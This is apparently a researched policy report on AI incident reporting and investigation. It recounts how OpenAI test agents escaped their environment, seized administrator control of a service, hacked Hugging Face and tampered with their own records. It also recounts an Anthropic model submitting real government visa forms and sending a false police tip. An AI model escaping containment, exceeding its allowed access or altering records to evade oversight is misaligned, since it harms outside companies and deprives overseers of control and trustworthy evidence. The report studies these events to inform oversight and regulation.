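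On August 3, the investigators proposed that OpenAI provide a broader set. OpenAI said that assembling it would take substantial extra time and preferred to go ahead with the existing set. The investigators agreed on the condition that they could describe the gaps clearly.

To measure the gaps in the records, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board during their second visit and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and they identified the agent behind only three of those. A closer search by OpenAI found six. The sample is small, so six out of 15 is only a rough estimate of the share of attack messages that could be traced, with a 95% confidence interval of about 16% to 68%.

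OpenAI repeated the exercise on a larger scale. It drew 2,000 random messages, narrowed them to about 300 that were clearly about attacking Hugging Face, and traced 25% of those to the transcripts it had supplied. Allowing for some missed matches, it estimated coverage (the share of relevant activity that a set of records captures) at roughly 30%. OpenAI had chosen the transcripts because they showed signs of the intrusion, but they left out most of the agents' activity in it.

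OpenAI sent the investigators this result on August 12 and invited them back to study a fuller set. This time it searched for every ExploitGym transcript from July 7 to 13 that mentioned the main message board, and no longer required particular signs that an agent was breaking into Hugging Face. It found 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set, and the two sets together came to about 1,300. The new rule was simpler, and outsiders could understand and test it.

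The larger set changed the investigators' account of events as well as their figures. They could now see who had written and read each message, so they could put the agents' projects in order. They also learned that one recurring label was the name of an agent that had given hundreds of assignments to others, not the name of a project phase as they had thought.

### Tracing 100 messages

To check the final set, the investigators drew another 100 random messages that the agents sent on the main board between July 7 and 13. An AI model searched all the transcripts for the action that produced each message. It found that action for 93 messages. For six more, it found the agent responsible but not the action, in some cases because the transcript stopped before the agent sent the message. It could not trace the remaining message.

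Wijk and colleagues concluded from this that agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the message board, but that the transcripts captured only slightly over 90% of it because many had small pieces missing. A separate calculation suggested that restarts of the agents' computing environments had erased 3% to 4% of the agents' activity, which fits this conclusion.

In a sample of 100, tracing 99 messages to an agent is compatible with a true share as low as about 94.5%, and finding the exact action for 93 is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 86% to 97%. The sample alone therefore doesn't quite justify "well over 95%", but coverage was still far better than the first set's 30%.

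The estimate also applies only to the main message board. The agents used other channels too, and messages sent there could not enter the sample. An agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board could be missing from the transcripts without lowering the estimate. OpenAI estimated that the main board carried at least 95% of the unauthorised messages sent through Artifactory, which the investigators thought plausible but did not check carefully.

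The agents had also tampered with some of the records, and the investigators could not rule out tampering that they had failed to notice.

Another weakness is that the investigators relied on AI to read most of the records. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), far more than three people could read in six days. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. They took no payment for the investigation, but OpenAI let them use about $400,000 worth of the model for free.

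The model mistakenly left a large amount of data out of one early chart and reported differences between two sets of transcripts where there were none. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it read about. The investigators saw no sign that it was lying to them but were not confident that they would have noticed. These problems matter less for the coverage estimate than for the account of the agents' motives, because a person can check fairly quickly whether an agent wrote a certain message but must read much more of the transcript to judge whether the model summarised the agent's intentions fairly.

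### Objections to the terms

Common Dreams quoted two experts, Arnold and Llerena, who objected that everyone who had examined the incident had, as far as they knew, done so at OpenAI's discretion. They called for a federal body that could demand documents and testimony, examine the systems involved and bring in outside experts such as METR.

METR had also wanted a more thorough approach. Shortly before the investigation began, it proposed that AI companies keep systematic records of such incidents and open the most serious ones to deeper inquiry, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The agreement with OpenAI covered only part of that proposal.

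Wijk and colleagues say they accepted it because METR's work depends on good relations with developers, and they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They admit that these concerns affected their decisions while drafting and editing the report and negotiating redactions, but they stand by its substantive claims. They also thought it valuable to begin while OpenAI was still investigating, and they praise the company for answering questions openly and providing more data when asked.

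To their credit, the investigators admit this, but readers cannot tell which passages would have been harsher if METR had not needed OpenAI's goodwill. OpenAI also suggested changes beyond redactions, and the investigators revised the report's emphasis and tone in response.

The history of the transcripts partly supports both sides. The investigators could not force OpenAI to share the larger set and could only tell it that they would publish the weaknesses of the smaller one. OpenAI then measured the gap itself and filled most of it. But a developer that wanted to keep the remaining records private could have stopped at 285 transcripts and let the report appear with a warning.

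A body like the one Arnold and Llerena propose could have demanded the larger set on the first day, along with the records from May, June and late July. It would still have had the same difficulty reading them, and it could not have recovered the activity that the restarts erased.

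## Incident reports from developers to governments

OpenAI decided how much to publish about the Hugging Face intrusion and which outsiders could examine it. Incident reporting laws leave developers less choice by requiring them to notify an authority of certain events by a deadline. California's SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026. The European Union's AI Act imposes a similar duty, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect on January 1, 2027. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that no US federal law clearly requires a developer to report that its agents have broken out of a test.

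### Detection and the first notice

In July 2026, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the police in Philadelphia. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the police criticised a delay of roughly two months. Even if the tip had been a reportable incident, California's 15-day deadline would not have covered most of that delay, because it runs from the day the developer discovers the incident. A developer that reads its logs less often can therefore report incidents later without missing the deadline.

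In New York and Illinois, the reporting period starts once a developer has learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a developer cannot delay the deadline by leaving its investigation open. But none of the three state laws sets a standard for how closely developers must monitor their models. They only require large developers to publish a description of how they identify incidents, and the Illinois requirement doesn't start until 2028.

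Some developers have delayed reporting incidents they knew about. Fischer and Presta describe how OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics, then took a month to tell the government, which it did by emailing a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its own investigation. A dedicated reporting channel would at least have replaced the general inbox. The California Office of Emergency Services' *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes the office's online portal, where developers and members of the public can report incidents confidentially.

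The state reporting forms cover only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The Frontier Model Forum warns that deadlines produce unreliable reports if they assume a company has already found the root cause. The state forms avoid this problem because a developer could complete one before knowing why its agents acted as they did.

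First accounts of an incident often need correcting, as they did after the Hugging Face intrusion. Under the state laws, a developer that learns more after its first report "may" file an amended one but doesn't have to.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets a timetable for incident reports. The Code is voluntary, but developers that sign it, as OpenAI has, can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories promise to send an initial report within two to 15 days, depending on the type of harm. They also promise to send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, send a final report within 60 days of resolving it, and keep the relevant records for at least five years.

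### How the laws compare

SB 53 served as a model for the other two states. New York passed a broader law, the RAISE Act, and then amended it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendment also cut the maximum penalties and delayed enforcement until January 2027. Illinois followed with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed on July 6, 2026.

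| | California | European Union | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | August 2, 2025; enforcement powers from August 2, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operated in New York | As in California |
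| What counts | "Critical safety incidents" | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law. The Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Essentially as in California | Essentially as in California |
| First notice | 15 days from discovery | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from a reasonable belief |
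| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | No separate deadline | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority |
| Updates | Optional | Regular updates and a final report under the Code | Optional | Optional |
| First recipient | Office of Emergency Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
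| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records requests | The AI Act's confidentiality rules | Exempt from public records requests | Exempt from public records requests |
| Who may receive it next | Legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies | National authorities; foreign regulators under confidentiality agreements | Other government bodies, including the attorney general | Legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies |

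In California, a large developer that fails to report an incident can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). New York and Illinois allow up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A developer is large if it and its affiliates together have annual revenue above $500 million.

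### The legal threshold and the Hugging Face intrusion

The definition of a critical safety incident matters more than the deadline, because an event outside the definition has no deadline. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives the full text of the definition that Illinois adopted, which California and New York essentially share. It covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results.
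- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Evaluations designed to elicit this behaviour don't count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Of the four kinds of event, only deception can be reportable before anyone is harmed.

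Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the Hugging Face intrusion "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not intended to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but that reading seems too broad. The exclusion applies only to the deception category and covers tests designed to elicit deception. OpenAI's test measured whether agents could exploit software flaws.

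The outside investigators reported on August 26, after Snow had spoken, that the agents had tampered with some of their records. An official with that evidence would have to decide whether the agents were trying to deceive OpenAI and whether their behaviour showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The answer could still be no, but it is less clear-cut than KQED's account suggests.

The developer applies this definition before any official does. If it decides that an event doesn't meet the definition, it files no report, and the state may never learn that there was a decision to review. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Fischer and Presta find that no breakout so far has clearly met the state threshold, so a developer could have complied without filing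 any reports.

An earlier version of New York's bill, published on the State Senate's website, set a lower threshold. It covered certain events that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". A regulator could have applied that test to the Hugging Face intrusion without finding an injury or a billion dollars of damage, but the amended law uses California's narrower definition.

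OpenAI now also wants California to require monitoring of models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass another company's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This would address both the narrow threshold and the lack of any duty to monitor.

OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office about the intrusion, although Fischer and Presta doubt that the AI Act required it to. The intrusion killed nobody and disrupted no critical infrastructure, and it arguably caused no serious harm to property or breach of fundamental rights. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding. The Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach once they know their model was involved. If the intrusion qualified,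 OpenAI's initial report was due by July 25, five days after it matched its records with Hugging Face's.

The AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. This is a better outcome than California's for anyone who wants an official inquiry, but it depended on OpenAI sending a notice the law may not have required.

### What officials can do with a report

California's Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports from developers and may review those from the public. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the office has no clear authority to make a company change its behaviour, and that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken the law. Both also need specialists who can assess an AI incident. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of SB 53, lists the sorting of incident information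 as one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

Officials in all three states may forward incident reports but don't have to. The text of SB 53 published by Counsel Stack lists the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies as possible recipients. Illinois has the same list, which doesn't include other states or the company whose systems an agent entered. In the payroll example, California could receive a report about the copied files, but SB 53's forwarding provision would not give officials a way to warn the payroll company.

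New York's office has more freedom to share incident reports. According to the insurance publisher IRMI, it may send them to other government bodies at its discretion, taking into account the severity of the incident and the need for coordination. It must also consider sending them to the state attorney general.

Forwarding a report can change how well the law protects it. All three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws, but federal disclosure rules govern any copy that a federal agency holds. A public records exemption also does not by itself stop a court from ordering the developer to produce the same facts in a lawsuit. California officials must therefore "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security before forwarding a report.

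Large developers must also send the states a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal deployment, normally every three months. These summaries could alert officials to a worrying pattern even if it never produces a critical safety incident, but Kwon and Casper pointed out that the California and New York statutes include no way to check them. The summaries are also shared less widely than incident reports. California and Illinois limit access to staff with a specific need to know, and their forwarding provisions do not mention the summaries, though New York's explicitly allows the office to pass them to other government bodies.

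Starting on January 1, 2027, California must produce an annual report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, but the public will see only anonymised and aggregated information. New York's first such report is due in 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029. Since no known breakout has clearly met the threshold, California's first report could contain little about a year in which agents entered several companies' systems. If it did include an incident, readers might guess which company was responsible, because so few train frontier models.

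Developers could eventually report to the federal government instead of California. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least as strict as California's. A developer that declares it will follow the designated rule counts as complying with California's reporting duties as long as it meets the federal standard, and breaks state law if it doesn't. Even voluntary federal guidance could therefore become binding on a developer that chose this route, if California found the guidance strict enough.

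The federal rule need not require developers to report to California, so the state could stop receiving reports directly and have to rely on the federal government to share them. New York prevents this by requiring developers to send the state a copy of each federal report when they file it. Illinois does not require copies, but it will accept a federal rule only if that rule also requires independent audits.

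### The visa applications and the federal response

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed an incident that affected the US government. While testing a model, the company had given it a practice copy of a government form to fill in. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. The department received 20 incomplete visa applications this way between May and August. It processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Hoefer reports that Anthropic itself told the government about the incident.

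Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act would clearly have required Anthropic to report the incident. The applications hurt nobody, and nothing in Hoefer's account suggests the model tried to deceive Anthropic. The amendment OpenAI proposed would probably not help either, because the model seems to have used an ordinary public form without bypassing any security.

The White House responded through its new Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump set up on October 4 to coordinate AI policy ("super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI). After Anthropic's disclosure, the task force told developers they must report any incident involving their models without delay and repair the damage quickly. Hoefer reports that at its first formal meeting, the task force asked Emil Michael, who oversees research and engineering at the Department of War, to design a process for developers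 to tell federal officials about breaches, hacks and similar events.

The demand says "must", but no clear statutory duty backs it. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and head of the task force, cited the visa applications as a reason to consider mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk (2026). The task force has 120 days from its creation, until about February 1, 2027, to make recommendations. Until then, it can rely on an accord that leading developers signed in September. The accord's principles are voluntary, though Trump called them "morally binding".

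In mid-October, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal agencies for standards (NIST) and cybersecurity (CISA) published voluntary practices for handling incidents that occur while developers train and test AI agents. Their document defines a "super intelligence control incident" as one in which an agent, without being instructed to, takes significant actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures for limiting the task or preserving human oversight. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the developer. Events caused mainly by an adversary, such as someone who plants hidden instructions for the agent to read, do not count.

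This definition covers far more than California's. The agents at OpenAI had taken administrator control of an internal software service by July 5, days before they reached Hugging Face. That alone would probably have been a control incident under the federal definition. A 72-hour deadline would have expired on July 8, about when the attack on Hugging Face began. A short notice probably would not have prevented the attack, since OpenAI's own staff knew much more and still resumed the hacking tests on July 7. But it would have given a government the start of a record that otherwise only OpenAI held.

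Hoefer thinks the visa applications also look like a control incident. That classification depends on whether an instruction to use a practice form counts as a control, and whether submitting an incomplete form is "significant". If officials decided the episode was not an incident, it might still qualify as a control near miss, which the practices define as an event that fell short of an incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

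Developers can share information about incidents and near misses with the three agencies. The practices also call for developers to keep tamper-resistant logs, preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agents did and analyze the root cause, and to strengthen controls before the systems resume work. Following the practices would give a later investigator the evidence they need, but the practices themselves set no penalty for developers that ignore them.

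Bills in Congress would legally require developers to report incidents. One of them, the AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced by Representative Nathaniel Moran, would have the Commerce Department decide which models are capable enough to be covered. According to the Gladewater Mirror, developers of those models would have to report dangerous activity within seven days of discovering it and send further details later. Reports would cover, among other things, attempts by models to evade human oversight or resist shutdown, theft of model weights, and some dangerous capabilities that a model had not yet used. Commerce would notify congressional leaders of the most serious cases within 48 hours and could share reports with intelligence and law enforcement agencies.

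Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a broader bill on frontier AI oversight, on July 23, as *Congress moves at tech pace* describes. If Congress passes neither bill before its current term ends in early January 2027, both will lapse.

### Should developers have to report near misses?

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published in September 2026 by the AI governance think tank GovAI, points out that the public learned of recent incidents from developers, breached companies, independent researchers and government testers, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. It recommends extending those laws to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends requiring independent investigations of sufficiently serious events, including serious near misses, and requiring developers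 to share the lessons across the industry.

The Frontier Model Forum objects that broad reporting duties would discourage voluntary sharing and produce noise. It warns that companies will interpret a vague definition of an incident differently, so officials will not be able to compare their reports. It adds that a legal duty to report does not give the recipient the staff to respond.

The worry about how to define a reportable incident is reasonable. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that the field had no agreed definition of an AI incident. A literal reading of "near miss" could cover thousands of routine test runs in which a model attempts something dangerous.

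Aviation has long dealt with this problem. In December 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a hill in Virginia while approaching Dulles airport, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood similar instructions for the same approach and narrowly missed the hill. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, responded by funding the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA has run since 1976.

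Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew file confidential reports with ASRS about things that nearly went wrong. NASA's analysts screen the reports, sometimes call the reporter for details, and then remove identifying information. They alert the FAA and others to urgent hazards and add many of the reports to a public database.

Reporting also gives pilots limited legal protection. The FAA may not use the reports to punish anyone, except where they concern accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation in another way, a pilot who reported it to ASRS within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, provided the violation was inadvertent and the pilot had no other recent violations.

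ASRS partly supports the Forum's position, because it is voluntary and people use it. But it receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, so a recipient with enough trained analysts can find the serious reports even in a large volume. Frontier developers would probably file far fewer reports, although each might take much longer to understand.

Aviation also requires some near misses to be reported. Operators must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, of a specific list of serious incidents, including in-flight fires, flight-control failures and certain near collisions, even if nobody is hurt. This is close to what GovAI wants, and the precise list meets the Forum's demand for clear definitions. An AI law could similarly require a report when an agent reaches the internet from a supposedly isolated test or gains administrator control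 of a system without permission. Developers could report less clear-cut events voluntarily.

Safe harbor would be harder to copy. The FAA can often detect a pilot's mistake on radar, so a promise of leniency is valuable to the pilot. AI regulators can rarely detect a near miss inside a developer. Most near misses also break no reporting law at present, so there would be no penalty to waive. Developers have more reason to fear lawsuits, and Hoefer notes that a candid report could be used against them in one. GovAI proposes testing safe harbor arrangements to encourage early and candid reports, but waiving only regulatory fines would do little to reduce this fear. An arrangement that also kept the facts from injured parties would have much greater drawbacks.

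Another strength of ASRS is that NASA, which receives the reports, does not punish the people who send them. Illinois, by contrast, sends each incident report to the attorney general, who can seek penalties. Clayton wants the public to see the government as "the cop on the beat". Policing may be a good way to get serious incidents fixed, but a developer deciding whether to volunteer an embarrassing near miss would probably prefer to tell an agency that doesn't enforce the law. NIST does not enforce AI law, so its role is closer to NASA's than the task force's is.

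In aviation, the NTSB investigates crashes, and a separate system, ASRS, collects confidential reports. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends a similar division for AI, combining mandatory, voluntary and public reporting with an independent agency that investigates significant incidents. The Hugging Face intrusion would go to the investigators because agents had broken into another company. The warnings inside OpenAI in May and June are better suited to a system like ASRS.

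But ASRS would have taken those warnings from individual engineers, without waiting for the company to decide whether to report. California and Illinois also protect some employees who raise concerns. Illinois protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they reasonably believe they are disclosing a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. An engineer who saw agents passing messages through a software service in May and only thought it odd would probably not have qualified.

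## Information sharing between developers

A state that receives an incident report may never tell other developers about it, even if their models have the same weakness. Developers can warn each other directly, and six have agreed to do so through the Frontier Model Forum.

### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

The Frontier Model Forum spent about a year preparing its information-sharing agreement. According to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum worked with its members' technical experts and lawyers to decide what rivals could tell each other and to set up legal protections. It also tested the idea on findings that companies were publishing anyway. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks (ways to make a model ignore its safeguards), the Forum helped notify researchers at other companies.

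In March 2025 all the members signed: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement is voluntary and covers three kinds of information:

- **Vulnerabilities:** flaws that compromise a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks or tampering with its training data.
- **Threats:** attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, including who is behind them and what methods they use.
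- **Capabilities of concern:** abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop biological weapons, hacking, or acting without human direction.

Companies may use what they receive only for safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses:

1. detecting threats
2. developing models safely
3. planning for incidents
4. testing models
5. improving safeguards
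6. safety research
7. writing internal safety policies
8. monitoring for misuse
9. finding flaws in a company's own systems

Safe development includes creating training data to correct a known safety gap. Such data might also make the model a better product, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether the company created it to improve safety or to improve the product.

Suppose a member finds its agents exchanging messages without permission, as OpenAI did in May 2026. This could count as a capability of concern because the agents acted without human direction. The member could describe the behaviour to the other five members, who could look for it in their own tests. But Hugging Face would hear nothing through this channel because it isn't a member. Neither is SpaceXAI or any startup, as Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* points out.

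The Forum says its legal and technical systems keep these exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. Its public descriptions don't explain who inside each company can read a report or what happens to a company that misuses one.

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for prompts that could serve both legitimate and harmful biological or hacking work. By May the Forum credited the first year of sharing with "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies.

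These claims may well be true, but outsiders cannot check them. The Forum gave no count of reports and no example of a flaw that one company fixed because another had warned it, so outsiders can hardly tell whether the six companies make excellent use of the channel or rarely use it. The Forum could publish the number of reports in each category, how many members contributed and how long repairs took, and doing so would not help an attacker much.

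The Forum plans to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers, and is exploring ways to share with governments.

### One company's view of model copying

In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a more capable one. Built In's *America's Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* describes this as a common technique for making cheaper models. It is controversial when developers covertly use another company's model, against that company's terms of service. OpenAI and Anthropic have accused several Chinese startups of doing this.

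In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three US companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect attempts to copy their models.

Developers might need each other's records to recognize a campaign spread across their services. For example, a campaign might split 6,000 accounts evenly among three companies' services. Each company might notice 50 accounts that behave alike and mistake them for one unusually active customer. If the companies compare their records and find the same payment details behind all 150 accounts, they have much better reason to suspect a campaign and look for the rest. OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations in much the same way in July.

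Just Security cites a think tank's list of evidence that companies could usefully compare: account details, network origins, patterns of behaviour and "hashed prompts". A hash is a short code computed from a piece of text. Two companies can compare hashes to check whether they received the same prompt without showing each other what a customer wrote.

A match can still be misleading. A university testing several models might send all of them the same thousands of questions from one network. If one company wrongly reports the university for copying its model and the others trust the report, the university could lose access to every major model at once. Companies therefore need to share their evidence as well as the suspect's name.

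The accused companies also have their own training data, which is evidence their accusers lack. When referees for the journal *Nature* reviewed DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model in 2025, the company's researchers replied that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that its base model had learned from web pages, some of which would have contained AI-written text. This reply doesn't settle later accusations about other models, such as the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios's claim that the Chinese company Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop its Kimi K3 model. US account records could show that someone collected Fable's answers in large numbers, but Moonshot's training records would be better evidence of what it did with them.

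Distillation matters for safety because a copied model can gain the original's abilities without its safeguards, as Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told a congressional subcommittee in June (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). If the copier then publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without the original developer watching for misuse. Meserole has also said that distillation helped to cut the US lead over foreign models from 12–18 months to 4–6 months. Even if the lead has shrunk that much, the figures alone can't separate the effect of copying from that of Chinese developers' own research.

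### Free-riding

Distillation threatens the US companies' revenue as well as public safety, so they have a commercial reason to share evidence about it. They have less reason to share other kinds of information. A company that reports a flaw alone spends the staff time, gives up secrets and takes on legal risk, while the other companies get most of the benefit. Each would therefore rather receive reports without writing any, which economists call free-riding.

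Suppose there are four developers. A developer who writes a report loses 3 points, and each of the other three gains 2. The table shows one developer's total.

| Other developers that report | If it reports | If it stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 |

In every row, the developer gets 3 more points by staying silent. If all four reason this way, each ends up with 0, even though each would have had 3 if all of them had reported.

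One remedy, proposed by Kolt and colleagues, is to give reports only to developers that contribute their own. A developer that doesn't report then gets 0 in every row, so it does better by reporting as long as at least two others do. This keeps sharing stable once it has begun but doesn't start it, since a developer that expects no others to report still loses by reporting first. Someone must also judge the reports, or a developer could qualify by submitting trivial ones. The Forum's public descriptions don't mention a minimum contribution.

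A developer has more reason to share suspicious accounts if the others reply with matching ones, because it then learns more about the campaign against it. Suppose reporting loses the developer 3 points and the replies are worth 4. The developer then gains 1 point by reporting, even if the others never volunteer reports, as long as they reply to its own.

A developer that discovers a dangerous ability in its own unreleased model can expect much less in return for reporting it. Members might therefore use the Forum's channel to share plenty of evidence about outside attackers but little about their own failures. A breakdown of reports by category would help test this.

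### What antitrust law allows

Companies also say that antitrust law makes them cautious. US law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain competition. Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal whatever the reason for them ("per se" violations). They judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits, an approach called the rule of reason.

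Antitrust law ordinarily allows one developer to send another a new jailbreak and the network addresses of the people using it, because both can still set their own prices, release models when they like and compete for the same customers. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, said that antitrust should not be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing".

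If the two developers agree that neither will release a new model before June, customers must wait, and neither company needs to fear that the other will get ahead. Even if both sincerely want more time for safety tests, they have restricted output much as a cartel would. Just Security warns that courts could treat such an agreement as illegal per se, and that safety justifications tend to fare badly even under the rule of reason.

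Some safety measures depend on this kind of agreement. Anthropic initially released its Mythos model, which was unusually good at hacking, only to selected partners. A limited release can delay copying, but not for long if a rival offers a comparable model to everyone. A developer might be willing to give the government 90 days to test a model before release, but not if its competitors allow only 30.

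Between these extremes, companies have to guess. If three developers compare evidence and each decides separately to close a suspicious account, they are fairly safe. If they agree to refuse the customer together, the refusal could look like a boycott. Meserole told Congress that Forum members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. His account is compatible with Bloomberg's report, which concerned detection, and suggests that the April collaboration was more limited than talk of companies uniting to "combat" copying implied.

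The uncertainty grew in late 2024, when the two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. A company can ask either agency for an opinion on a specific plan, but the answer often takes months, while a jailbreak may be useful to attackers within a day. Meserole also asked for clearer guidance on export controls, which can restrict the sharing of sensitive technology with people from other countries.

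Just Security calls fear of antitrust law a central reason that developers don't collaborate more. Its evidence comes largely from companies' public statements and from what their employees say off the record. These sources are well placed to know, but antitrust law is also a convenient explanation for a company that would rather not help its rivals. The article was also written by people who had drafted a legislative proposal to change the law. An exemption would at least remove the legal excuse and reveal how much of the reluctance came from free-riding and secrecy.

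### The Banks-Schiff bill

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced such an exemption on July 23, 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) lists six risks that companies could work on together:

- a hostile state stealing, distilling or weaponising AI in a way that significantly threatens national security
- AI substantially helping someone to build or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
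- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee AI or shut it down
- AI improving itself, or other AI, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the above
- unauthorised access that creates such a risk or benefits a hostile state

Under the bill, companies could exchange information about a covered risk without notifying anyone, but the exchange could not include prices or costs, and the bill would not permit price-fixing, market division or boycotts. Companies could also agree to delay or limit the development, release or use of AI, but only if they first sent the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the proposed restriction. The department would have to keep the notice from the public.

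In either case, a company facing a lawsuit would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and that any other purpose it had was insubstantial. A company receiving information would also need internal controls to limit other uses of it. The attorney general could ask a court to stop collaboration that violated antitrust law. Even a well-meant plan could lose its protection if it was likely to increase the listed risks overall.

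These conditions are fairly strict as written, but the bill lets companies delay a release after notifying the department, without approval or a waiting period. Two companies could notify the department on Monday and stop a release on Tuesday. Officials would then have to decide whether to go to court, perhaps without the technical evidence to judge whether the danger was real. Since the notice is confidential, customers and smaller rivals might not know about the agreement.

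An earlier version for the House's defense bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), would have required notices to go to the FTC as well, and would have denied the exemption whenever either agency determined that companies were acting in bad faith or being unreasonably anticompetitive. That would have protected the public better, but made it harder for a company's lawyers to promise that a conversation was legally safe.

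The sponsors have tried to pass the exemption as part of the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for decades. Schiff and Banks filed it as an amendment to the Senate's version on July 13, according to the Congressional Record, but the Senate did not act on it that day. In September, Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) cited an unnamed source who said the exemption was now in the defense bill. Two days later, Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) reported only that senators had secured it earlier in the year.

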